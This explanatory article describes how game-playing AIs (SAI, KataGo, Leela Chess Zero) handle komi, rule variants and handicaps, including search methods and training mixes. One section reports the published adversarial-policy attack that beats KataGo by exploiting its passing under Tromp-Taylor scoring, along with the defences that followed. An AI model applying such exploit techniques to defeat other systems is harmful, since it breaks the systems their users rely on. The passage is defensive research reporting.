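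In the game with a komi of 1.5, Oh repeated his moves from the game with a komi of 3.5, and the two games were identical for 15 moves. SAI then played a different move, which Morandin and colleagues take as evidence that its decisions depend on the komi. They are probably right, because SAI rated its position as slightly worse in the second game, but a single pair of games can't rule out chance variation in the search as the cause.

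### Playing for a larger margin

SAI has its own version of dynamic komi. Its search averages the win rate over a range of komi values, set by two parameters, λ and μ, instead of using only the real komi. SAI's main author gave an example in the forum thread *New networks Leela Zero, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose SAI is Black at a komi of 7.5 and estimates its win rate at 80%. With λ at 0.3, it moves 30% of the way from 80% to 50%, which gives 71%. It then finds the komi that would give it that win rate, perhaps 9.3. With μ at 0, the other end of the range is the real komi, so SAI values each position by its average win rate over komi values from 7.5 to 9.3. If both parameters are 1, SAI always acts as if the game were even.

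SAI sets the komi range at the position where it has to move and keeps that range for the whole search. Otherwise, a line in which SAI blundered away its lead would be evaluated with a more generous komi, which would hide the blunder.

In one set of experiments, Morandin and colleagues used these settings only when a strong network's estimated win rate was above 50%. The strong networks' results as White were:

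| λ | μ | Wins against itself | Average winning margin | Wins against the weaker network | Average winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 64.2% | 17.5 | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 60.8% | 18.7 | 95.5% | 24.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 52.5% | 22.4 | 90.7% | 36.2 |

A λ of 0.5 more than doubled the winning margin against the weaker network without measurably lowering the win rate. Against an equal opponent, every extra point came with a greater risk of losing. When SAI used the most extreme setting throughout the game, with both numbers at 1, its win rate as Black against itself fell from 30% to 0.5%.

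The settings gave less consistent results when SAI was far behind. When its opponent had two handicap stones and the komi was 6.5, two of the strong networks had won less than 5% of their games. A λ of 0.5 raised this to 12.0% for one and 22.5% for the other but made no noticeable difference for the third network. The effect was inconsistent at other handicaps.

Morandin and colleagues also compared SAI with a strong 9 × 9 network for Leela Zero. Two strong amateurs judged 20 wins by each program over the weaker SAI network, without knowing which program had played. SAI, with λ at 1, won these games by an average of 16.0 points and Leela Zero by 6.3. The amateurs found no wasteful moves in 18 of SAI's games and 11 of Leela Zero's. But Leela Zero won 359 of 400 games against SAI itself. λ was also 1 in that match, although SAI's main author recommends 0 against a strong opponent, so the score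 probably exaggerates the difference between the networks.

### Training on the margin alone

If players want large margins, a network could learn to predict the margin instead of who wins. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) tried this on the 9 × 9 board in *Leela Zero Score*. The margin on the board is the same at any komi, so such a network would not have to relearn a win condition when the komi changed.

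The first SAI paper predicted a problem with choosing moves by their average margin. Suppose one move wins by half a point 90% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, while another wins by 20.5 points 30% of the time and otherwise loses by 5.5. The average margins are 0.4 and 2.3 points, so a program that maximises the average margin will choose the second move, which loses 70% of the time.

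After 1.4 million games, the network was rated about 1,500 Elo points below SAI, a gap at which it should win about one game in 5,600. It also lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and co-author of the paper. The program often had a clear advantage but rarely gave up a few stones for a better result elsewhere. In balanced positions, it repeatedly lost by trying to increase its lead when a narrow win was available.

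Pasqualini and colleagues ran the experiment only once, and they divided the margin by 81 to fit it into Leela Zero's existing search, which may have added to the weakness. One point then changed a move's value by only 0.012, a difference that the search's exploration term, designed for win rates, could easily outweigh. Even so, a gap of 1,500 points in playing strength is strong evidence against using the margin as the only target, at least without major changes to the search.

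### SAI on the full board

Morandin and colleagues also started a 19 × 19 training run on volunteers' computers, with support for any komi and for large handicaps. They warned on their project page that the program would be "quite weak for many months". Earlier posts in the forum thread support this. One user played three successive networks against the commercial program Zen, set to 2, 3 and 4 dan (amateur expert ranks). SAI won 4, 2 and 1 games in the three 20-game matches.

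In January 2020, users in *New networks Leela Zero, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence* (2020) tried an endgame problem at a komi of 0, in which White can win by exactly one point. Five successive networks searched it with 10,000 simulations each. Four chose one of the five winning first moves, and one chose a losing move. The networks rated their chosen moves at 51% to 55%, which suggests that none had solved the problem, since a certain win should be close to 100%. Bill Spight, who knew the solution, also found mistakes in the continuations they predicted. On the full board, SAI could accept a komi of 0 without retraining, but at this stage its values weren't precise enough to find a one-point win.

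## KataGo: rules and komi as inputs to one network

KataGo, the Go program that David Wu first published in 2019, takes the komi and the rules as inputs, so its policy and value outputs can depend on both. With the same stones on the board, the policy output can favour a risky move for Black at a komi of 7.5 and a safe one at 0.5. SAI's network doesn't receive the komi, so its policy output for a given position is the same at every komi.

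Both players in KataGo's training games try to win at the real komi, which avoids the main weakness of networks with one output per komi.

### How the rules reach every point of the board

The network's first set of inputs is a stack of 18 grids that show the stones, the last five moves and similar details. The second is a list of ten numbers about the game as a whole:

| How many numbers | What they describe |
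|---|---|
| 5 | Which of the last five moves were passes |
| 1 | Komi divided by 15, from the viewpoint of the player to move |
| 2 | The ko rule |
| 1 | Whether suicide is legal |
| 1 | The parity (odd or even) of the komi and board size together |

A ko is a position where the players could capture and recapture a single stone forever. A simple ko rule forbids recapturing immediately, while a superko rule forbids repeating any earlier position. Positional superko compares only the stones, and situational superko also compares whose turn it is. Suicide is a move that removes the player's own stones by filling their last adjacent empty point. Parity matters because komi values of 5.5 and 6.5 nearly always give the same winner under area scoring.

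The first layer runs small filters over the grids to produce between 96 and 256 channels, depending on the size of the network. At the same time, it multiplies the ten numbers, g, by a table of learned weights, W, and adds the result to the channels:

h(x, y) = filters(x, y) + W g

W g contains one number for each channel, called a bias, which is the same at every point (x, y). If White is to move and komi is 7.5, the komi input is 7.5/15 = 0.5. A channel whose weight for komi is 0.4 then has 0.2 added at all 361 points. At a komi of 6.5, the amount added would be about 0.17. When Black is to move, the input and its effect are negative.

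The network receives the komi at every point on the board, but its filters combine only nearby points. To predict the winner, it has to compare the komi with the territory on the whole board. Wu therefore added global pooling to two or three of the later blocks and to the policy output. For some of the channels, the pooling computes the average over the board, that average scaled by the board's width, and the maximum. Another layer turns these values into biases and adds them to the other channels.

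The evaluation of a local move can then depend on who is ahead at the current komi. Wu compares this to strong human players, who prefer simple moves when winning and complications when losing. After about two days of training, a version without global pooling was rated 1,153, compared with 1,329 for the full version. Global pooling also helps with ko fights, where a threat in one corner can decide a capture in another, so the gain isn't all due to komi.

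### Rules that Wu added in 2020

In the paper's training run, every game used area scoring, and only the ko and suicide rules varied. Version 1.3 of the program, described in KataGo's *New Run, JP Rules, Handicap play, Lead Estimation*, added Japanese-like rules and many other combinations. Wu trained new networks for them between January and June 2020. The KataGo rules document lists these options:

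| Option | Choices |
|---|---|
| Scoring | Area or territory |
| Ko | Simple ko, positional superko or situational superko |
| Tax | None, no points for empty points in a seki, or the same with a further two points off for each separate living area |
| Suicide of several stones | Legal or illegal |
| Button | Half a point for the first player to pass, or nothing |
| White's bonus for N handicap stones | 0, N − 1 or N points |

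*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), a study of attacks on KataGo, confirms that KataGo's training randomized the scoring, ko, tax, suicide and button rules and gave the network the chosen rules as inputs.

Territory scoring was the hardest to add. At the end of a game under Japanese rules, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them, but a program playing itself needs a rule that settles this automatically. If it played on to capture the dead stones, it would fill in its own territory and lose points.

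Wu solved this by adding two cleanup phases after the players stop. In the second, every move earns one point, so if Black needs four moves inside Black's own territory to capture dead stones, the moves fill four points and earn four back. The first phase changes only the ko rules, so that the players can make any protective moves the change requires. Without it, each player would avoid passing second, because the opponent would then move first in the cleanup and could earn a point for a protective move.

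The result is close to Japanese rules but differs in some cases, such as a rare corner position known as "three points without capturing".

Some rule changes may need no new training. Wu expects a network trained under the simple ko rule to work unchanged in a program that also bans "sending two, returning one", a way to prolong a game by repeatedly giving up two stones and recapturing one. This prediction is untested but plausible, because the ban affects very few positions.

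### The mix of training games

An input is useful only if the training games vary it. In the paper's run of 4.2 million games, Wu varied the settings as follows:

- **Komi.** The program drew it from a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, cut off at three standard deviations and rounded to a whole or half point. In 5% of games the standard deviation was 10.
- **Ko and suicide.** Games were split evenly between positional and situational superko, and between legal and illegal suicide.
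- **Board size.** At first 37.5% of games were on the 19 × 19 board, rising to 50% after two days. The rest used boards from 9 × 9 to 18 × 18, with larger ones more common.
- **Handicaps.** In 5% of games, Black got a random number of extra moves at the start, up to three on the full board. In 90% of these, the program adjusted the komi to make the game even.
- **Unusual openings.** Another 5% of games branched off early. The program picked three to ten moves at random, played the one that the network rated best, and set a fair komi.

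By these figures, about 17% of the komi draws gave 7.5, or around 700,000 games over all board sizes. Only about 0.08%, or around 3,400 games, gave 0.5, the usual komi for handicap games under territory scoring. The network doesn't need many games at each value, because it can learn how the win rate changes with komi and generalise to values it has rarely seen. Its predictions at 0.5 depend much more on this generalisation than its predictions at 7.5 do.

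Lopsided handicap games were also rare. Only a tenth of the 5% were played without a compensating komi, so at most 0.5% of all games, or about 21,000, gave Black the full benefit of extra moves. The other handicap games trained the network on positions with extra black stones, but with a komi that compensated for them.

Wu thought these settings probably had little effect on strength or learning speed, and included them mainly to make KataGo better at analysing amateur games. According to the KataGo methods page, training on mixed board sizes was at least as fast as training on 19 × 19 alone, up to the level of human professionals. What the network learns on small boards, where games are short, apparently carries over to large ones.

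### Ownership and score predictions

KataGo's network predicts ownership and score as well as the winner. For every point on the board, the ownership output gives a number between −1 and 1 that estimates which player will own it at the end. The score output gives a probability for each possible final margin, including komi.

Training compares the score output with the actual margin in two ways. One part of the loss depends only on the probability that the network gave to the exact margin. The other compares running totals of the predicted and actual distributions, so it penalizes near misses less. Suppose a player wins by 3.5 points. If the network put all its probability on 4.5, the second part is 1 before weighting. If it put everything on 23.5, the second part is 20. The first part penalizes both predictions equally.

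Wu added these outputs to give the network more precise feedback than the result of the game. If the network expected to win but lost because it misjudged one corner, the win-or-loss label doesn't show where the mistake was, but the ownership labels do, because the largest errors are in that corner. For the same reason, KataGo plays its self-play games to the end instead of stopping when one side is clearly losing, though it searches less once the result is nearly certain.

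When Wu removed the ownership and score outputs, the rating after about two days fell from 1,329 to 1,139. The reduced version would have needed roughly 1.65 times as much training to catch up. Wu ran each comparison once, and all the rating games used a komi of 7.5. The result therefore shows that these outputs speed up learning, but not that they help KataGo adapt to a new komi.

### An objective that users can change during search

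The score predictions also let KataGo search for more than a win. If x is the final margin, the search maximises the expected value of

u(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second term rewards a better score. In it, b is the width of the board, c sets how much the score matters, and x₀ is the average margin that the network predicts at the start of the search. To compute the second term, the program treats the margin as normally distributed, with the average and standard deviation that the network predicts.

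On a 19 × 19 board with c at 0.5, finishing 10 points better than expected is worth

0.5 × (2/π) × arctan(10/19) ≈ 0.15

The curve flattens, so going from 40 to 50 points better than expected adds only about 0.03. This rewards the program for likely, modest gains but gives it little extra for gambling on a huge one. Pasqualini and colleagues' network, which predicted only the margin, had no such limit and often lost by trying to increase a narrow lead.

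A change from certain loss to certain win is worth 2, so at these settings KataGo would give up as much as 7.7 percentage points of win probability for 10 extra points. Suppose move A wins 80% of the time with the expected margin, and move B wins 75% of the time with a margin 10 points better. Ignoring the spread of possible margins, the totals are:

| c | Move A | Move B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
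| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.53 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | B |

A user can change c between two moves of the same game without changing the network's weights, because the formula is ordinary program code and the network outputs the win probability and the margin separately.

The network's predictions don't change with c. Wu set c to 0.5 for the first two days of self-play and 0.4 after that, so the network learned from games in which both sides played for score as well as the win. If a user sets c to 0, the search aims only to win, but the value output still predicts results under the old mixture of goals. This probably matters little for small changes to the goal. It would matter more if the new goal reversed the winner, because the network has never learned from games in which both sides tried to lose.

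The formula also works when a player is far behind. If White expects to lose by 30 points, x₀ is −30, and reducing the loss to 20 is worth the same 0.15. The search can therefore still distinguish good moves from bad ones when every move has a win rate near zero. Dynamic komi also addresses this problem.

The average margin can misrepresent who is ahead. Suppose Black will win by 40 points with probability 0.2 and otherwise lose by 3. The average is 5.6 points in Black's favour, but Black needs more than 3 extra points for an even game. KataGo therefore gained a second estimate, the lead, which is how many points a player is ahead of a fair game. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu explained that the search would keep using the average margin because replacing it might break the mathematical basis for adding the two terms.

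### Settings for handicap games

A programmer can account for White's bonus in a handicap game by adjusting the komi alone. With nine stones and a komi of 0.5, a bonus of 0, 8 or 9 points gives White 0.5, 8.5 or 9.5 points in total. Because the network takes komi as an input, users can also apply dynamic komi, and both the policy and value outputs will respond.

KataGo uses a separate input, called the playout doubling advantage, to correct the assumption that both players are equally strong. In some training games since 2020, one side ran more playouts (search simulations) than the other, and the network received the ratio. A value of 1 means that a player has twice as many playouts as the opponent, and 2 means four times as many.

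In a handicap game, White can use this input to evaluate positions as if Black searched much less. White's estimated chances at the start are then better than against an equal opponent, and the program can prefer moves that a weaker player is likely to answer badly. The adjustment is approximate because a person's mistakes differ from those of a KataGo network with fewer simulations.

KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a separate network that imitates human players of a given rank. Users can also set it to predict how people would play in handicap games.

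### How well the network adapts

Wu's strength matches don't test how well KataGo adapts to other komi values, because all of the about 21,000 rated games against the programs ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero used a komi of 7.5. Wu also selected networks during training for their strength at that komi. Before a new network could generate self-play games, it had to win at least 100 of 200 test games against the current one. The test games varied the ko rules and board size but always used a komi of 7.5 with no handicap.

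KataGo's matches against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's recreation of AlphaZero for Go, show that one network can learn many settings and still play very well at the standard one. KataGo won 239 of 400 games with 1,600 simulations per move. ELF was trained on only one board size and one set of rules, using about 50 times as much computation. KataGo's efficiency came from several improvements at once, so it isn't evidence that varied rules help.

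Wu's paper leaves out two useful tests of the komi input. A simple, direct test would have two copies of KataGo play each other at a komi of 0.5, one with the correct input and the other with 7.5. Another would match KataGo against a network trained only at 0.5. Wang and colleagues used a komi of 6.5 in all their games, but this was as common as 7.5 in the original training mix, so their results are weak evidence of how KataGo handles unusual values.

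Reports from KataGo's developers and users suggest that it adapts least well in positions where a scoring rule makes an unusual difference. The methods page describes a few problems with Japanese and Chinese rules in rare seki positions. Wu suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training and can handle rarely active channels badly. The problems became less serious in later runs without it. The evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that a network can receive the correct scoring rule and still misapply it.

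Some users of KataGo 1.16.0 saw the program crash on 19 × 19 positions with extreme komi or results, according to the release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026). The policy output contained infinite or undefined numbers, probably because of very large values inside the network. The next version rescaled the weights to make this less likely. The crashes occurred with one software library, so they were partly a problem of numerical precision.

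The evidence is mixed on how well KataGo plays on boards larger than 19 × 19. The methods page reports that the 2020 networks, trained on boards from 7 × 7 to 19 × 19, played at a high level on boards in the 20s and 30s. But the 2025 release notes warn that the default networks play "extremely poorly and nonsensically" on boards well above 25 × 25, and recommend a network with extra training for large boards.

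Using one network for all settings saves separate training runs, but the network doesn't necessarily play as well as possible in each. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* presents a network trained further on 9 × 9 games for several months, using three powerful personal graphics processors. It is much stronger on that board than the main networks, which had also trained on 9 × 9 games. Specialised training may also help with an unusual komi or scoring rule.

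### When the territory rules changed

Around the start of 2021, Wu corrected KataGo's territory rules, which had handled basic cases of double ko death differently from Japanese rules. In a double ko death, a group is dead even though there are two kos to fight over. Version 1.8 introduced the correction.

According to the revised KataGo rules, networks trained before or in early 2021 may still misjudge these positions in the new program, so users need to update both the program and the network.

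An old network in the new program receives the same input for territory scoring as before, but it learned what that input means from games under the old rule. Changing the rule in the program doesn't change what the network learned. An input therefore lets a user choose only among rules used in training.

Wu gives no figure for how often this mistake affects a game, but it is probably very rare. An earlier revision of the cleanup rules, which also dealt with unusual ko positions, probably made a difference in fewer than 1 in 1,000 games.

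### An attack that uses the scoring rule

Wang and colleagues found a more dramatic failure under a rule that KataGo had trained on. They trained an adversary program by playing it against a fixed KataGo network. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, although its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It was not good at Go in general, and amateurs could beat it.

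The adversary surrounds one corner and elsewhere scatters stones that KataGo could easily capture. KataGo then passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under Japanese rules, or in an ordinary game between people, the scattered stones would be dead and KataGo would win. But under Tromp-Taylor rules the stones stay on the board, and an empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player, so KataGo gets no points for most of its apparent territory.

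Suppose the adversary, as Black, has 25 stones and surrounds 20 empty points in the corner, for a score of 45. KataGo has 30 stones and a komi of 6.5, for a score of 36.5. The adversary wins by 8.5 points, although KataGo could have won easily by playing on and capturing the adversary's scattered stones.

Some people suspected that KataGo was following human rules in these games. Wang and colleagues rejected this explanation because they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play. KataGo was using a form of Tromp-Taylor rules that was at least as common in its training as any other rule set. Wu estimated that this form made up a few percent of the training data, or as much as 10% to 20% if near-identical rules are included.

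The network may still have failed to separate the rule sets. Under territory scoring, passing in such a position is safe because the cleanup phases let KataGo capture the dead stones afterwards, and this habit may have carried over to area scoring. Alternatively, self-play may rarely have produced an opponent who left so many hopeless stones on the board and then passed. To help distinguish these explanations, one could change only the scoring input in these positions and check whether the probability of a pass changes.

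The attack stopped working when KataGo used 32 or more simulations per move. Against a version of the adversary that took KataGo's search into account, KataGo lost 88% of games with 8 simulations per move and 8% with 16. Two passes end the game, so even a shallow search can reach a finished position and its true result.

Wang and colleagues also wrote a defence that works without search. It forbids KataGo from playing inside territory that it can't lose even if the opponent moves repeatedly, and from passing while it has a legal move elsewhere. Against this defence, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

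The defence made KataGo slightly weaker in normal play, by about 30 Elo points. Without search, the defended version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original, and with 2,048 simulations per move it won 461. The defence also created a new weakness. In a seki, the player who moves first loses stones, so the right choice may be to pass. In one position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the defended version had to play into the seki and lost by 25.5. Another adversary learned to set up such positions.

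In version 1.16.0, KataGo's developers added a less restrictive safeguard. When a pass would end the game, a search with enough simulations has to examine both passing and playing on. Like Wang and colleagues' defence, this changes the program's code but not the network.

When Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the defended version, it exploited a different weakness, in how KataGo evaluates large ring-shaped groups. This attack doesn't depend on the scoring rule, and it won 72% of games even when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move.

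### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's training continues on volunteers' computers, and in 2026 its developers adopted transformer networks. The May release could train transformers but couldn't yet use them to play. Later that year, AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reported that switching the company's Go analysis service to KataGo's strongest transformer had made the analysis significantly stronger at about the same speed.

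In July 2026, KataGo played a three-game match in Seoul against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who received a two-stone handicap. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5 points, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

At the start of the third game, Shin was 18.5 points ahead and had an estimated win rate of 99%. That estimate is much too high for a person playing KataGo, though it may be sensible for two equal players. If it had been accurate for all three games, Shin would have had only a 3% chance of losing at least one. The Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, which 观察者网 cites, noted that KataGo had won overwhelmingly in earlier two-stone games against professionals. KataGo lost the third game but made up about 7 points of its initial deficit.

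Shin also had the advantage in thinking time, with five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't compute during Shin's turns. Neither report gives KataGo's handicap settings, so it isn't known whether KataGo was playing as if against a weaker opponent or an equal one.

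## Handicap play in chess: experiments and match records of Leela Chess Zero

KataGo's training included some handicap games and an input for unequal amounts of search. Leela Chess Zero's ordinary networks had neither, so at piece odds they forecast an almost certain loss from the first move. The program can still win if a weaker opponent makes mistakes, so in practice it has to keep the game difficult until that happens.

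The developers gave the finished program this goal in stages. They adjusted the value output in 2023, fine-tuned the network on odds games in 2024, and changed the search in 2025. They tested each stage on Lichess with bots (automated accounts) that anyone could challenge. Larry Kaufman, a chess grandmaster who tunes the bots and runs them on home computers, reported in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the five bots passed a million games in December 2025.

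### From the draw score to contempt

The oldest adjustment is the draw score, which the developers used for Armageddon and which wasn't meant for piece odds. Since 2020, users have been able to set the value d of a draw, and the search then values a position at W + d × D − L, where W, D and L are the chances of a win, draw and loss. Changing d has little effect at piece odds. If the network gives a player without a knight a 0.5% chance of winning and a 6% chance of drawing, the value is −0.93 when d is 0 and −0.99 when d is −1. Both values are accurate for equal players, but against a weaker opponent the chances themselves are wrong, and the draw score doesn't change them.

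Contempt, which the developers added in July 2023, changes the assumed opponent instead. The user enters one player's Elo rating and the rating gap between the two players, and the program converts the network's W, D and L into estimates for players of those strengths. Leela Chess Zero's *Releases* describes this as an Elo-based transformation of the value output.

A model that is simpler than Leela's own formula shows the effect. Give each position a score m, where +1 means a 50% chance of winning and −1 a 50% chance of losing. Then

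W = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − m)/s)) and L = 1 / (1 + exp((1 + m)/s))

and the rest is the chance of a draw. If s is 0.75, an even position has a draw rate of 58%, which is about what Lc0 gives for its strong networks at the start of a game. A missing pawn costs about 1 point on this scale, so a missing knight puts m at around −3. Suppose one move keeps m at −3, another lets it fall to −4, and contempt adds 2 points to both:

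| Position after the move | Contempt | Win | Draw | Loss | W − L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = −3 | Off | 0.5% | 6.0% | 93.5% | −0.93 |
| m = −4 | Off | 0.1% | 1.7% | 98.2% | −0.98 |
| m = −3 | On | 6.5% | 43.5% | 50.0% | −0.44 |
| m = −4 | On | 1.8% | 19.1% | 79.1% | −0.77 |

Contempt increases the better move's lead from 0.05, which the search's exploration term can easily outweigh, to about 0.34. Like dynamic komi in Go, the adjustment restores the differences between moves in a position that looks lost. Leela's version also adjusts how decisive the estimates are to match how accurately players of the given ratings would play.

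The first odds bot, LeelaKnightOdds, went online in November 2023 with an ordinary network. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*, its search assumed a rating of 3300 for the program and 2800 for the opponent. It had played over 1,800 games by early 2024. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimates that it played at about 2630 in rapid games and 2700 in blitz, which gives each player only a few minutes, on the international chess federation (FIDE) scale. These estimates are rough because few opponents had FIDE ratings above 2500. In bullet games, which give each player about one minute, it won 178 games and drew 2 against opponents with an average rating of 2560.

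These results came without any retraining, but contempt has a cost. It doesn't affect the policy output, which still favours moves that suit a game between equals, and the search needs many visits before the adjusted values can overrule it. Lc0 therefore advised users to search at least 10,000 nodes per move. (A node is a position in the search tree, so the number of nodes is roughly the number of simulations.)

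### The missing bishops

Contempt worked less well with larger handicaps. In their first tests, the developers got reasonable play with up to a rook and a knight missing, but poor play when they removed bishops. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, from December 2024, reports that play got worse quickly as more pieces were missing. When bishops were missing, the network seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the weaknesses in its pawn structure.

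A bishop moves only on squares of one colour. Without it, the other pieces and the pawns have to guard those squares, and a pawn structure that is sound in ordinary chess can have holes. An ordinary network rarely encounters positions with a bishop missing and the pawns still on their starting squares, so it may have evaluated the pawns as if the bishop were there. This explanation is inferred from the program's moves, since the developers don't report examining the network's internal calculations.

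Contempt only converts the network's estimate to account for a weaker opponent, so it can't correct this kind of mistake. If the network misjudges the pawns because the board is unfamiliar, the converted estimate will contain the same error.

The developers found that the best contempt settings for larger handicaps were close to those for knight odds. If contempt worked by matching the exact gap between the players, queen odds should have needed very different settings from knight odds. They concluded that contempt helped mainly by producing sensible openings and avoiding forced exchanges, whatever the handicap. At first they relied on networks that happened to play particular handicaps well. The bots offered rook odds, queen odds and queen for knight, where Leela gives up its queen and the opponent gives up a knight.

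### Fine-tuning on games between unequal players

In 2024, the developers began fine-tuning networks on odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the first training data as knight-odds games between the contempt version of Leela and an engine that imitates strong human players.

Some of the imitators came from Maia, a family of networks with the same design as Leela but trained on human games. Each version predicts the moves of players at a given rating. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that Maia predicts a person's exact move up to 53% of the time, compared with about 43% for versions of Leela. The Leela project later trained its own imitators.

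Kaufman says the training sets contained 100,000 to 500,000 games. Kaufman estimates that training from scratch would take millions of games, though it might eventually produce a stronger network.

In these games, White was always the strong engine, with a piece missing, and Black was the imitator, with a full set. Kolby Mcgowan, a developer who generated many of the games, explained in Kaufman's thread that the network learns odds play for one colour and human play for the other. When Black is to move in the search, the policy output gives the replies a person would probably choose. The value output, trained on the results of these games, predicts how a strong player without a knight does against a weaker one.

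Fine-tuning therefore corrected every part of the forecast that a handicap makes wrong: the starting position, the opponent's policy and the probability of each result. Contempt had changed only the result probabilities. The developers report that the odds network needs fewer nodes to find reasonable moves and plays much better with several pieces missing. It no longer needs contempt to identify positions that are difficult for the opponent.

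### First matches with the odds network

The new network's first notable result was an unofficial match on Lichess against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Each side had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. Leela played all 18 games without a knight, winning 14, drawing 2 and losing 2. Marcogio9 compares this with the best earlier result at that speed, the engine Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches against grandmasters.

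Two other matches come closer to comparing the old and new versions. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the results of knight-odds matches against David Navara in March 2024 and Awonder Liang that December. The two grandmasters had almost the same rating. Navara, who faced an ordinary network with contempt, won 6 games, drew 2 and lost 2. Liang faced the odds network and won 1, drew 7 and lost 6.

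Leela's score rose from 30% to 68%, a difference of about 280 Elo points. The developers credit the odds network with a "tremendous improvement". The network probably explains much of the difference, but the two matches totaled only 24 games. They were played nine months apart, and the developers had been adjusting the bot's settings during its first months online. The opponents also differed, and equal ratings in ordinary chess don't guarantee equal skill at using an extra knight.

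### Networks trained on one colour and one handicap

White was always the stronger side in training, so the network learned to treat Black as the fallible human. If Leela played Black without a knight, the network would reverse the roles. The developers solved this with an option called SwapColors, which exchanges the colours before the network evaluates a position, so that Leela's pieces appear as White's, as they did in training.

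This fix only requires changing the program's code, but it can't reproduce the training positions exactly. Because Leela moves second when playing Black, its position after the swap is one move behind the positions the network was trained on, in which White moved first.

Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, cites a survey of blitz games from that spring in which the queen-odds bot was weaker as Black. An opponent needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2767 to break even when Leela played White, but only 2607 when it played Black. Kaufman noted that the network had trained only as White. But Leela's developers put the usual difference between the colours in odds chess at about 100 Elo points, so one-sided training may account for only about 60 points of the 160-point gap.

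The networks were less specialised for particular handicaps. One network, trained on knight and rook odds together, played both for more than a year. In July 2025, Kaufman's *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* described a new network trained for rook odds. It was no better at rook odds than the current one, but when playing without other combinations of pieces, such as two knights or two bishops, it was about 100 Elo points stronger than the queen-odds network that the bot had been using. Training at rook odds apparently also helps a network play without two knights.

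Kaufman's comparison used engines that imitate people, as do most of the project's tests of new versions. This makes the tests quick and repeatable. But the networks also train against such engines, so they may learn to exploit weaknesses that real players don't have.

### When more search made the program weaker

A longer search normally makes a chess program stronger, but the fine-tuned odds networks unexpectedly benefited only up to a point. The developers had to limit the search to about 800 nodes per move for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds.

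This happens because the program uses the same rule to choose moves for both players inside the search tree, so at the opponent's positions it looks for the opponent's best reply. The fine-tuned policy output gives higher probability to humanlike replies, so they get most of the visits early in the search. As visits accumulate, the search shifts toward the strongest reply, even if few people would find it, and therefore stops treating the opponent as fallible.

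Suppose Leela is a queen down and can either set a trap or play a safe move worth −0.3. The natural reply to the trap loses material and gives Leela a value of +0.6, while a better reply that is hard to find gives Leela −0.8. If the natural reply has received 8 of the first 10 visits, the trap is worth 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and Leela should set it. After 1,000 visits, the search may have given 950 to the better reply. The average is then 0.05 × 0.6 − 0.95 × 0.8 = −0.73, and Leela plays the safe move. The safe move is correct against a perfect opponent, but it makes the game easier for a person with an extra queen.

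Ameya Joshi, an independent researcher, proposed a solution in *Search-contempt*. The method has the same name as the paper and adds one setting, N_scl, which limits how well the opponent can search:

1. When it is Leela's turn in the search tree, the program selects the move with the highest Q + U, as usual.
2. When it is the opponent's turn, the program does the same until the position has had N_scl visits.
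3. It then freezes the visit counts at that position. From there on it picks the opponent's replies at random, in proportion to the frozen counts.

In the example, an N_scl of 10 would keep the split between the two replies at 8 to 2 however long the search continued. The program could still use its extra nodes to search deeper after each reply and to improve its own moves. If N_scl is larger than the number of nodes in the whole search, the split never freezes and the method is the same as ordinary search.

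Joshi tested both searches at queen odds against the same opponent:

| Nodes per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

Increasing the search from 100 to 20,000 nodes hardly improved results with ordinary search, while every increase helped with search-contempt. Joshi doesn't identify the opponent or give the number of games, so the margin of error is unknown, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 56 percentage points. The comparison is also much better controlled than a match against a person, since only the search changed.

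Joshi estimates that the new search also improved the bots' results against people online by about 150 Elo points. This estimate is less certain because the bots faced different people before and after the change.

### The cost of assuming a weak opponent

A low N_scl can also lead to bad moves. For queen odds, the developers limited the opponent to 40 nodes, which they judged to be the level of a player with even chances against the bot. Users noticed that the bot sometimes made simple blunders soon after the opening, and Kaufman thought the low limit was the likely cause. If the opponent's good reply has no visits when the counts freeze, the program will never consider it at that position.

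In one example from Joshi's experiments with ordinary chess, when N_scl was 5, the program chose a pawn move that led to a position its network rated at 0.004, or almost even. The position was actually losing, with a value of about −0.82, but the five visits the program allowed the opponent weren't enough to reveal this. Ordinary search preferred a rook move that kept the game level.

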